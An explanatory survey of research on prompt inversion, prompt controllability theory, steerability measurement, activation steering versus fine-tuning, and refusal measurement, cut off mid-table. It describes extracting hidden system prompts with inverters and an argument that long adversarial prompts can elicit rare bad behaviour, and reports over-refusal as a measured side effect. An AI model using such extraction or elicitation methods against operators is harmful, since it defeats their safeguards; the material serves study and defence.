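An inverter can recover a prompt from a model's text even when the model's probabilities are hidden. Output2prompt collects several answers to the same hidden prompt, and its inverter writes the prompt that probably produced them. Inverters that use text also seem to transfer better to other models than those that use probabilities. When Nazir and colleagues trained PILS on Llama 2 and used it on Mistral 7B Instruct, it scored 37.7 for word overlap on general instructions, compared with the 61.0 that the output2prompt paper reported for the same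 model. Nazir and colleagues suspect that PILS had learned details specific to Llama's probabilities.

Open weights make hidden prompts easier to recover. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) considers an attacker who has the model's weights but sees only text from the service that uses the hidden prompt. This is realistic for companies such as DeepSeek, which publish their weights and also run public services. The attacker can generate any number of training pairs locally, without sending suspicious requests to the service.

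Different prompts can lead to nearly the same answers, so the output may not determine which one the operator wrote. *PTP* (2026) trains a model to generate text backwards from the answer to the prompt, and therefore counts any prompt that would produce a sufficiently similar response as a success. That would be enough for a competitor who wants to imitate a chatbot. But someone looking for a password in the prompt needs the exact characters, and the output may contain no trace of them unless the model repeats them.

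An operator can therefore reasonably expect a long system prompt to stay partly private, but shouldn't rely on its secrecy for anything important, so passwords and customers' data don't belong in it. The more ordinary danger is that the model writes out part of the prompt, as happened with the secret code "noragrets".

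## What a prompt can reach in theory

Prompt inversion starts from an output that the model has already produced. For any other output, there may be no prompt that produces it. Engineers use control theory to work out which positions a robot arm can reach with its motors, and the same mathematics applies to language models if one treats the prompt as the control.

### Reachable tokens

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, considered a fixed text $x_0$ and a prompt $u$ that comes before it. The reachable set contains every output $y$ that some prompt of at most $k$ tokens can produce:

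$$R^k(x_0) = \{\,y : \text{the model outputs } y \text{ after } u + x_0 \text{, for some } u \text{ with } |u| \le k\,\}$$

The model always picks the most likely token, so each prompt has one output. A model is controllable if, for any text and any possible output, some prompt of any length makes the model produce that output from that text. Nobody can check that, so there is also a version that can be measured. A model is *k*–ε controllable on a set of texts and targets if at most a share ε of the targets is unreachable with a prompt of up to *k* tokens.

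"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for prompts that made a chosen token the most likely next one. It tested three open-weight models, Llama-7B, Falcon-7B and Falcon-40B. For prompts of four or more tokens, the search used gradients to choose token swaps, much as AutoPrompt does. It found prompts of at most ten tokens that worked for more than 97% of the tokens that came next in Wikipedia, and for at least 85% of the 75 tokens that the model already ranked most likely.

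Targets drawn uniformly at random from the whole vocabulary, most of which make no sense as a continuation, were harder to reach. Prompts reached 46% of them on Falcon-7B. Yet four or fewer prompt tokens were enough to make some of the least likely tokens the most likely. Among the tokens reached, original rank had little effect on how long the prompt had to be.

A failed search doesn't prove that a token is unreachable, since a better search might have found a prompt. Bhargava and colleagues did prove a limit for a single attention layer. For each token, such a layer outputs a weighted average of vectors from all the tokens in view. Suppose someone wants a particular output vector for token *i* of the fixed text. Without a prompt, the layer's output has a part that points in the wanted direction and a part at right angles to it, $Y_\perp^i$, which the prompt has to cancel. No prompt of *k*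 tokens can do so if

$$\|Y_\perp^i\| > k\,\gamma_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{g_i}\,\sigma_v M_u$$

Here $\sigma_v M_u$ is the maximum length of the vector that one prompt token can contribute, $e^{\alpha}$ is the most attention it can receive before rescaling, and $g_i$ is the total attention that the fixed text receives on the same scale. If the unwanted part has length 3 and $\gamma_i$ is 0.5, five prompt tokens are too few. Six might be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

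The limit rises in proportion to the prompt's length, so longer prompts can overcome more of the fixed text's influence. But the limit applies to exact vectors inside one layer. A full model has many layers, and many different vectors would make the same word the most likely, so a developer can't use the theorem to determine which words are out of reach.

### From one token to a whole answer

Making one token the most likely is much easier than controlling a long answer. If a prompt gave every token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.9, the model would produce that exact answer only 0.003% of the time. Always picking the most likely token removes the randomness, but each prompt then leads to only one answer. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, there are $V^{10}$ ten-token prompts and $V^{100}$ 100-token answers, so nearly all the answers are unreachable with a ten-token prompt.

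Bhargava and colleagues also searched for a new prompt for each passage and target, whereas a system prompt has to work for messages nobody has written yet. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) illustrate the difficulty with a vocabulary of three tokens. There are 27 ways to assign a one-token reply to each one-token message, but only three possible one-token prompts, so a prompt of that length can select at most three of the 27. They also constructed a transformer (the kind of network behind nearly all language models) in which a single soft-prompt vector can select any of the 27.

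Most of the unreachable answers are gibberish that hardly anyone would want. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) therefore consider only "meaningful" sentences, which they define as anything that could be assembled from pieces of sentences on the internet, whether or not it is true. They also require a minimum probability, because random sampling gives almost any string a tiny chance. They call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some input makes it generate that sentence with a probability close to 1.

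Soatto and colleagues conclude that well-trained chatbots are controllable in this sense, but their proof relies on the strong assumption that every possible next token results from exactly one choice of a certain earlier token. Real models don't seem to work like this. When Petrov and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens, they got only 24,426 different completions. Soatto and colleagues postulate, without proof, that the relation is effectively one-to-one between meanings, which they treat as groups of equivalent sentences. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) notes that the probability of reaching a given meaning may be negligible in practice.

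A more practical approach is to ask about one property of the answer. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, divide a property such as formality into *N* bands and sample a user's possible requests. If the number of sampled answers *m* satisfies

$$m \ge \max\left(N,\; \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

then, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the sample includes every band that occurs with probability *p* or more. For ten bands and $\delta = p = 0.05$, 104 answers are enough. This works for any model with text-only access. Repeating it from many different openings shows which bands are reachable from nearly all of them.

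Cheng and colleagues asked three small models for stories at levels of formality from 0 to 1 and told them after each attempt whether the result was too formal or too informal. The researchers had checked by hand that some input could produce the requested levels. With no examples in the prompt, none of the models covered the whole range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B didn't. A model can thus fail to produce a level of formality when people ask for it in an ordinary way, even though some other input would produce it.

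### Drawing out old skills and adding new ones

The theory also covers which *tasks* a prompt can make a model perform. Petrov and colleagues analysed prefix-tuning, which trains vectors at every layer. Any typed prompt has an equivalent prefix, so a prompt can't do anything that a prefix in the same position can't. Most prefixes have no equivalent typed prompt.

Suppose token *i* gives a share $A_{ij}$ of its attention to token *j* of the content. A prefix that attracts a share $a_i$ for itself changes this to

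$$A'_{ij} = (1 - a_i)\,A_{ij}$$

If a token gives 0.6 of its attention to "lamp", 0.3 to "cracked" and 0.1 to "Tuesday", a prefix that takes half leaves 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. "Lamp" still gets twice as much as "cracked". For a prefix of one vector, the layer's output changes from $t_i$ to

$$t'_i = a_i\,v + (1 - a_i)\,t_i$$

where $v$ comes from the prefix alone and is the same whatever the content. The prefix can push the output in one fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the content. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can change which tokens attend to which.

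They trained small transformers on lists of numbers to see how this affects learning a task. The last two columns show how often the model got the whole answer right.

| New task | What the original training covered | With a trained prefix | With changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort in descending order | Only ascending order | 0% | 85% |
| Sort in ascending order, then add 1 | Sorting and adding 1, separately | 93% | – |
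| Replace each number by how often it occurs | Sorting and adding, but no counting | 0% | 92% |

In the last row, the prefix and the weight change had the same number of trained parameters, so the prefix didn't fail merely because it was small. A prefix could, however, reliably select a task the model had already learned. One model was trained on four tasks with nothing to indicate which one was wanted, and it got each right about a quarter of the time. A suitable prefix raised this to between 90% and 98%.

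The exact limit on attention holds only in the layer where the prefix acts. The prefix also changes the vectors that reach the next layer, which can alter attention there, though less freely than fine-tuning can. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly tested toy problems. A large model has learned so many skills that combinations of them cover most of what people ask for, and if it writes out its reasoning, it can apply them one after another. Being limited to existing skills therefore restricts it much less than it restricts a model trained only to sort digits.

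*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the Bayesian account of prompting, in which a prompt can change how much each known task counts but can't add a new one. Suppose a model has learned only about coins that land heads 30% or 70% of the time. Coin flips in the prompt can move its predicted chance of heads anywhere between those figures, but even a thousand heads in a row won't raise it above 70%. Genewein and colleagues argue that only tuning the weights can overcome such limits.

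### Transformers built to follow any prompt

*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) shows that a single attention head with suitable fixed weights can approximate any continuous function if it gets the right prefix. Petrov had set out to prove nearly the opposite, that the limit described above keeps prompting from doing everything, but failed to find a counterexample.

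The prefix works like a table of sample inputs and outputs, and attention looks up the nearest entries. For example, a prefix that imitates squaring could store 1 → 1, 2 → 4 and 3 → 9. An input of 2.2 would then give roughly 4, although the right answer is 4.84. A longer prefix with more entries would improve the accuracy without requiring a larger model. For functions of whole sequences, the number of layers has to grow in proportion to the sequence's length.

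Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, go further and construct a transformer that runs programs. The prompt lists simple instructions, such as to move along a tape, write a 1, or jump to another instruction if the current cell holds a 0. The transformer writes down each step and uses this record to keep track of the state. A single transformer of fixed size can compute every computable function, given a prompt that depends on the function but not on the input. The written steps are essential, since transformers without them can't even determine whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic and attention that goes entirely to the highest-scoring token.

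These results are compatible with the limit on attention. Petrov (2025) explains in *Universal In-context Approximation* that the lookup table doesn't require the content tokens to attend to each other differently, because each one attends to the prompt. The failed sorting experiment used a trained model, whereas researchers chose the universal models' weights for the purpose. Petrov says it is an open question whether training ever produces such weights, and whether models trained on internet text have them.

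A model can also be universal in this sense without having learned anything. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that even one attention layer with random weights can approximate any reasonably smooth function, given the right soft prompt. All the information about the function has to be in the prompt, so anyone writing the prompt would already need to know the function's values.

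### Prompts that are too short or too long

Soft prompts have an advantage in these proofs because a vector can hold much more information than a token. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu et al., 2026) proves several limits for typed prompts. If the answer is long enough compared with the prompt, adding the prompt barely changes the answer's average log-probability per token. If the prompt is long enough compared with the question and answer, the model gives an answer nearly the same probability whichever question follows the prompt, provided the questions have the same length and last token. Both results follow from attention being a weighted average, in which a part of the text has little effect once it is a small enough share of the whole. When the prompt's length is proportional to the answer's, some transformers avoid both problems.

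The theorem about short prompts still allows a short prompt to have a large effect. Suppose a prompt raises the probability of an answer's first token from 0.001 to 0.9 and doesn't change the model's predictions for later tokens. The whole answer becomes 900 times as likely, but over 1,000 tokens the average log-probability per token rises by only 0.007. A short instruction to write in French can work similarly, because once the first sentences are in French, the model will probably continue in French without the instruction.

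The long-prompt theorem doesn't give the length at which a prompt becomes too long for a given model. A token whose attention score is 20 higher than another's gets about 485 million times the weight, so a short question could in principle still affect the output after an enormous prompt. People routinely get different answers to different questions about the same long document, which suggests that the threshold for current models is often well beyond the length of such documents.

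Yu and colleagues also prove that, for certain sets of questions, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers from prompts of manageable length. This appears to conflict with the program-running transformer constructed by Qiu and colleagues. The results probably differ because that transformer can give all its attention to one token, so a longer prompt never dilutes it, and because it may write out intermediate steps before the answer. Yu and colleagues instead attribute the difference to its special construction, but their theorem covers every transformer with ordinary attention, including specially constructed ones.

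Even when a suitable typed prompt exists, it may be very hard to find. Yu and colleagues show that finding the best one is NP-hard, even for a single question and answer, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. This is a worst-case result, and ordinary searches often succeed.

There is also a bound on how far a prompt's success rate on *N* examples can differ from its success rate in use. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it takes about 100,000 examples to guarantee with 95% confidence that the two rates differ by at most 10 percentage points. Prompt optimisers work with far fewer, presumably because they choose among sensible instructions, while the guarantee has to cover every string of tokens and every transformer.

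### Behaviours that keep some probability

Developers usually train a model to make unwanted behaviour rare. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) argue that prompts can still trigger it. Within their framework, such prompts exist for any behaviour the model has some chance of showing, and longer prompts can make the behaviour more likely.

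The framework treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, with a starting weight of $\alpha$ on the bad one. Each sentence of the prompt is evidence about which part is speaking. If every sentence typical of the bad part adds at least $\beta$ to the log odds on average, then after *n* sentences its weight $w_n$ satisfies roughly

$$\log\frac{w_n}{1-w_n} \ge \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + n\beta$$

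If the behaviour is rudeness, with $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\beta = 1$, seven sentences bring the rude part's weight to about one half, and twelve bring it above 99%. If training made $\alpha$ a million times smaller, a user would need only 14 more sentences. An opposing system prompt would lower the starting odds, but a user could still reach the same outcome with a longer conversation.

The argument depends on the evidence continuing to accumulate. Training could break this assumption by making a model more guarded as suspicious text piles up. The prompt may also need to be impractically long. Softmax gives every token some probability, so no behaviour has a probability of zero. But if $\alpha$ were $10^{-30}$ and $\beta$ only 0.001, the prompt would need about 69,000 sentences, or more than a million tokens at 20 tokens each. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every behaviour is within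 practical reach, but it does show that a low rate of bad behaviour under ordinary prompts is weak evidence about the rate under prompts chosen to cause it.

Soatto and colleagues also conclude that a skilled adversary could steer a chatbot almost anywhere, but they point out that its designer can control the sampling process. A program outside the model can check a partial answer and stop it before it reaches forbidden content, so what the user sees no longer depends only on what the prompt can make the model do.

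## How precisely prompts steer, and how they compare with changing the model

An ordinary request may not produce the text a user wants, even when some other prompt would. A model asked to make a paragraph harder to read may also make it longer and more formal. Steerability is the degree to which a model makes the requested change and no others. To measure it, researchers have to track several properties, because a score for difficulty alone would miss the added length and formality.

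### Two kinds of error

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) treat each text as a point with four coordinates: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They compute all four with simple rules. Difficulty, for example, depends on sentence length and syllables per word, and formality on the mix of parts of speech. They scale each coordinate so that the middle 95% of their source texts fall between 0 and 1.

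Let $z_0$ be the position of the source text, $z^*$ the requested position and $\hat z$ the position of the model's rewrite. The steering error is the distance between the last two, $\|z^* - \hat z\|$. It has a part along the requested direction, called miscalibration, and a part at right angles to it, which consists of side effects. With $e = z^* - \hat z$, and $u$ for an arrow of length 1 from $z_0$ towards $z^*$, the two measures are

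$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{|e \cdot u|}{\|z^* - z_0\|}, \qquad \text{side effects} = \frac{\|e - (e \cdot u)\,u\|}{\|\hat z - z_0\|}$$

Miscalibration is relative to the distance requested, and side effects are relative to the distance the text actually moved.

Suppose a text has a difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4, and a user wants the difficulty raised to 0.7 with no change in formality. Here are four possible results:

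| Rewrite | Difficulty, formality | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the source | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Too small a change | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Right difficulty, too formal | 0.7, 0.6 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Too small a change and too formal | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The second and third rewrites have the same steering error, but asking for a harder text would help only with the second. The exact copy has no side effects, so a low side-effect score may only mean that the model changed very little.

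### A test with 2,048 rewriting goals

Chang and colleagues took 64 texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and film synopses, and set 32 goals for each. Each goal changed three of the four coordinates by between 0.1 and 0.7 and left the other unchanged. A template turned the goals into requests, adding "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for those above 0.5. Unusual combinations such as "more formal but shorter" counted as much as common ones.

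Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking levels at random. For scale, a goal that changes three coordinates by 0.4 each is 0.69 away from the source text. The median for side effects was 0.718, so in a typical rewrite the unrequested movement was almost three-quarters as large as the total movement. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters in Llama 3.1 reduced median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.455, but larger models had nearly as many side effects as small ones.

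Many of the side effects follow patterns in human writing. Difficult texts tend to be formal, and Llama-3.3-70B made texts more formal when the request mentioned only difficulty. Its error was 0.404 when a request called for moving difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 when it called for moving them in opposite directions. The Bayesian account of prompting would predict this, since a request for difficult prose is also evidence that formal prose should follow.

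Better prompts mostly helped models make changes of the right size. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding advice on how to alter each property and dropping the instruction to change nothing else reduced miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects remained severe. Best-of-N sampling helped more. With four samples, Llama-3.1-8B reached an error of 0.404, lower than the 0.429 that the much stronger GPT-4.1 reached with one. After that, each doubling of the samples lowered the error by at most 0.031. The program selected answers by the steering error itself, so selection could not exploit flaws in a substitute score. A developer can use this method only for properties that a formula measures well.

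Chang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning, using the steering error as a penalty. This was an easier test with two coordinates, difficulty and formality, and each request changed only one of them. The table shows averages:

| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Before training, best of 128 answers | 0.210 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
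| After training | 0.119 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

Training reduced the error by more than half, entirely by reducing miscalibration. The untrained model had changed the text too little, and in 13% of cases it returned the source unchanged. Training it only to avoid side effects reduced them to 0.03 but raised miscalibration to 1.46. An exact copy of the source would score only 1, so some of the changes must have gone far past the target or in the wrong direction.

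Before training, requests to move difficulty and formality in opposite directions caused more side effects (0.330) than requests to move them together (0.216). Training nearly closed this gap, but mainly by raising side effects for the second group to 0.322, so this reported benefit is weaker than it looks.

### Asking for two properties at once

The newest models in that test date from the first half of 2025, so its figures may well overstate the errors of today's leading models. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (Labroo, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) is more recent, but also used fairly small models, with 11 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers asked for six properties, such as humour and formality, at levels from 0 to 4. GPT-4.1 then compared the resulting texts in pairs, in both orders. A score of 1 means the texts ranked exactly as requested, and 0 means their ranking had no relation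 to the request.

These are the scores for stories. In each cell, the first number is for a request that mentions one property, and the second is for a request that also sets a random level of another property. The researchers paired humour with persuasiveness, clarity with politeness, and formality with assertiveness.

| Property | Llama 3.2 11B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 0.81 → 0.33 | 0.95 → 0.74 | 0.92 → 0.88 |
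| Persuasiveness | 0.80 → 0.58 | 0.97 → 0.70 | 0.93 → 0.83 |
| Clarity | 0.45 → −0.07 | 0.92 → 0.29 | 0.89 → 0.64 |
| Politeness | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.98 → 0.72 | 0.96 → 0.92 |
| Formality | 0.93 → 0.77 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| Assertiveness | 0.67 → 0.41 | 0.98 → 0.89 | 0.97 → 0.89 |

When asked for different levels of a single property, Gemma and Qwen produced text that matched the order of the levels almost perfectly, even though a request like "humour level 3" is vague. Most scores fell when the request included a second property, although Qwen's fell little except on clarity. The judge might have confused the two properties when both varied, but that would explain only part of the drop, because Gemma scored only 0.35 on clarity even when politeness stayed at a fixed level.

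Labroo and colleagues measured only the order of the texts. A model that produced five barely distinguishable levels of humour could still score 1, so these results don't show whether the models were miscalibrated. They do suggest that developers should test requirements in combination, since a model that can be controlled well on each one separately may not be controlled well on them together.

### Prompts against activation steering

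People who can open up the model have other ways to control it. Activation steering adds a vector $w$ to the model's internal signal $h$ at one or more layers while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength. A simple way to find $w$, called difference in means, is to record the signals for texts that show a behaviour and for texts that don't, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. Another way uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe each signal as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. If one feature is active mainly in texts about baseball, amplifying it should make the model write about baseball.

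Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared these methods with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The model had to work the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

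An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5. If any score is 0, the overall score is also 0, so a fluent answer without the concept gets 0. A language model wrote the steering prompt for each concept, while the trained methods had 144 examples, half of them containing the concept. The table shows the average results for each of two models.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
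|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to internal signals) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA (small matrices added to the weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting clearly beat the activation methods. It also beat fine-tuning on the larger model, but only tied with LoReFT on the smaller one. The larger model's advantage is almost entirely in the first row, presumably because it follows instructions better. The fine-tuned models learned each concept from just 72 positive examples, so the result is weak evidence of how fine-tuning would perform with thousands.

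The sparse autoencoders' poor score was partly due to bad labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to topics using the tags on Stack Exchange posts, and tuned each feature's strength separately. On several forums, the chosen features came close to LoRA's score in *AXBENCH*, though prompting still did better. But they kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so their result shows that some features steer well, but a developer who wants a particular behaviour may not find a good feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as a controlled form of damage to the model, more useful for research than for products.

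Results depend heavily on how specific the goal is. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) set goals at three levels of detail, for example expressing autonomy, expressing it through self-directed choices, and using the word "self-authored". The overall scores for personality goals on Gemma 2 9B are out of 4. RePS trains a steering vector on pairs of wanted and unwanted answers.

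| Method | General aim | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Difference in means | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| RePS | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

Steering did as well as prompting on the two broader levels, but its performance fell sharply or collapsed when the goal was a particular word. A vector added to every token can plausibly give the whole text a tone, but it isn't well suited to making one word appear once in the right place.

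### Stronger steering, worse text

Activation steering did better in a study of summaries. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) used difference-in-means vectors to change the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries by 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. In small models, steering gave stronger control than prompting. Llama 1B's summaries of news articles had an average sentiment of −0.08 with a neutral prompt, 0.27 with a prompt that encouraged optimism, and 0.79 with a steering strength of 2. Both methods worked better in larger models, but prompting improved more and caught up.

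Stronger control is a questionable advantage here, because a summary should reflect its article. At high strengths, the steered models invented happy or unhappy events to suit the requested tone, and at still higher strengths they repeated the same words. Prompting had a negligible effect on quality. An accurate summary of a debt crisis can't be very cheerful, so some of prompting's apparent weakness may be faithfulness to the source.

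Combining prompting with steering gave the best balance. With a matching prompt, Gemma 12B needed a steering strength of only 0.5 to shift sentiment by about 0.5 in either direction, compared with about 1.5 without the prompt. Braun and colleagues also tried switching off the steering vector at any token where the model's signal was already past the average for the wanted behaviour. This reduced the damage to the text but weakened control.

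Toxicity was the hardest property to induce by steering. Steering strong enough to overcome the models' safety training mostly produced repeated toxic keywords instead of toxic summaries.

### A wider count of side effects

*AXBENCH* checks only whether a steered answer is fluent and relevant, so it would miss a loss of mathematical ability. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, therefore built SteerScope, which tests 23 methods on the same two Gemma 2 models. It has eleven measures of side effects, including knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and needless refusals. For each one, they divide the loss caused by steering by the length of the scale, then take the average:

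$$D = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} \frac{\text{score without steering}_j - \text{score with steering}_j}{\text{length of scale}_j}$$

For measures where lower scores are better, such as bias, the subtraction is reversed. A value of 0.12 means the measures worsened by an average of 12% of their scales.

Some newer steering methods beat prompting on the *AXBENCH* score. The best known comes from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which trains small modules to imitate a prompt's effect on the model's internal signals, with a strength that varies by token. A-PSR, the version that acts at every layer, raised the concept score on Gemma 2 9B by 1.30 out of 2, but its average side effect was 0.12. No activation method in SteerScope put more of the concept into the answers than the prompt did without also causing more side effects.

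The conclusion barely depends on how much weight each side effect gets. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings, and in 99.9% of them no alternative beat the prompt on both concept strength and side effects for the 9B model. The figure was 92% when the weightings concentrated on a few measures. But a method that fails this test can still be the right choice for someone who needs more of the concept than the prompt delivers and can accept the side effects.

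SteerScope also includes a direct comparison with fine-tuning. The first three columns below show changes on scales from 0 to 2 for Gemma 2 2B answering in English. The last column shows how much of the overall improvement remained on average when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Kept in other languages |
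|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Full fine-tuning (13 concepts) | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 68% |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 79% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

Full fine-tuning inserted the concept more strongly than the prompt did, but lost about six times as much relevance. Some loss is unavoidable in this task, because an answer about cooking that keeps mentioning a bridge is less about cooking. The prompted model was much better at including the concept while still answering the question. Since the task rewards that, the table probably makes prompting look better than it would on a task such as writing in a company's house style, where the wanted change doesn't make the answer less relevant.

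Steering's side effects can include improvements as well as damage. In SteerScope, some weak interventions improved scores on unrelated tests, and reversing the vector removed the improvement or turned it into a loss. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open-weight models. The effects were common and often one-way. Braun and colleagues also saw a one-way effect in Qwen 32B, where steering towards toxicity made summaries more negative, but steering towards negative sentiment did not make them noticeably more toxic. Ong and colleagues could largely predict side effects before steering. The size of an effect depended mainly on the behaviour being steered, and its direction could be predicted well from the unsteered model's internal signals.

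Even when developers can predict side effects, they have to decide which ones matter. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) recommends checking general abilities, then the properties most closely related to the target, and then whether those properties hold on unusual or hostile inputs. If the goal is fewer needless refusals, for example, the most closely related property is whether the model still refuses unsafe requests. A developer who looked only at an average over eleven measures could easily miss a failure to refuse them.

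### Choosing between prompts, steering and fine-tuning

The table below compares the three approaches on the points that usually decide the choice.

| | Prompt | Activation steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Text only | The running model's internal signals | The weights, or a provider that offers training |
| Preparation | Writing and testing | Usually examples of each behaviour, and a search for the right strength | Examples and a training run |
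| Extra cost per call | The prompt's tokens, every time | Almost none | Almost none |
| Fine gradation | Words such as "slightly", or numbered levels | A strength that can take any value | Mostly fixed by the training |
| Persistence | Users and long conversations can weaken it | Continues for as long as the operator applies it | Remains until someone replaces the weights |
| Side effects | Usually smallest, but often present | Grow with strength | Depend on the data; unrelated skills can suffer |

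For customers of closed models, the choice often depends on which methods they can access. Where all three are available, activation steering saves little, although its low running cost is often the main argument for it. *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) estimates that with 4,096 tokens of text in a 7-billion-parameter model, a 100-token prompt takes up about 2.5% of the memory for cached keys and values, compared with 0.02% for a steering vector and 0.39% for a small LoRA. The prompt's share shrinks as the conversation grows, and it adds well under 1% to the computation. Cost matters more when the prompt is long and the inputs are short. A shop that attached a 2,000-token prompt to a million 50-token messages would process two billion tokens of instructions for 50 million tokens of messages, and fine-tuning might then pay for itself.

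The strongest argument for activation steering is that it allows fine adjustments. A developer who wants summaries to be 10% more cheerful can raise the steering strength gradually, which is more exact than changing the wording of a prompt. But the effect isn't proportional to the strength. In the summarisation study, a strength of 1 raised Llama 1B's sentiment by 0.28 and a strength of 2 raised it by 0.87, so the developer still has to measure the output and adjust. A prompt is the better choice for getting a particular word or format, with a mask or a checking program if it has to appear every time.

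Prompts are weakest when the behaviour must persist against a user's wishes. Wu points out that a cleverly worded request can override an instruction to avoid a subject, and that RePS resisted such requests when used to suppress a concept, while prompting did not. The steering vector isn't part of the text, so a user can't contradict it as they can a system prompt. A prompt does persist in the sense that every later token can attend to it. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) gives this as a reason to study whether changing the signals of only the earliest tokens can also have a lasting effect.

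Fine-tuning makes most sense for a stable, high-volume task with plenty of good examples, or for an ability the model lacks. It can also control the size of a change better than prompting, as it did in the rewriting experiment, though side effects remained there. GEPA outperformed reinforcement learning, which is a reason to try a better prompt first, especially when the model's main problem is misunderstanding the task. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) rates fine-tuning as more reliable than prompting, which is sensitive to wording and the order of examples, but more expensive and harder to reverse. How hard it is to reverse depends on who runs the model. A company that keeps the original weights can restore them at any time, but it can't easily remove one learned behavior and keep the rest.

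A developer can start with a prompt, which takes minutes to change, and use it to find out what behaviour users want. Once that behaviour has stopped changing, the developer can train it into the weights. In 2021, Anthropic did this training step with its HHH prompt.

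## Safety instructions: refusals and the conduct of agents

An operator who can't train a model has to put safety rules in the prompt. Some of these rules, such as an order to refuse dangerous requests, concern what the model writes. Others concern what it does when it can send emails, edit files or use the internet. Rules about refusals are easier to test, because the model only has to separate the requests it should answer from those it shouldn't.

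### Better judgment or more refusals

Suppose an operator adds "Be safety-first" to a system prompt, and the model then refuses more dangerous requests. The model may have become better at recognising danger, or it may be refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless questions such as how to kill a frozen computer process.

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates these possibilities. Imagine that the model gives every request a danger score and refuses if the score exceeds a threshold. Unsafe requests score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. If $H$ is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and $F$ is the share of safe ones, then

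$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so $z(0.5) = 0$, $z(0.8) = 0.84$ and $z(0.9) = 1.28$. The distance between the two groups' average scores, $d'$, is larger when the model is better at telling the groups apart. The position of the threshold, $c$, is lower when the model refuses more readily.

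| | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
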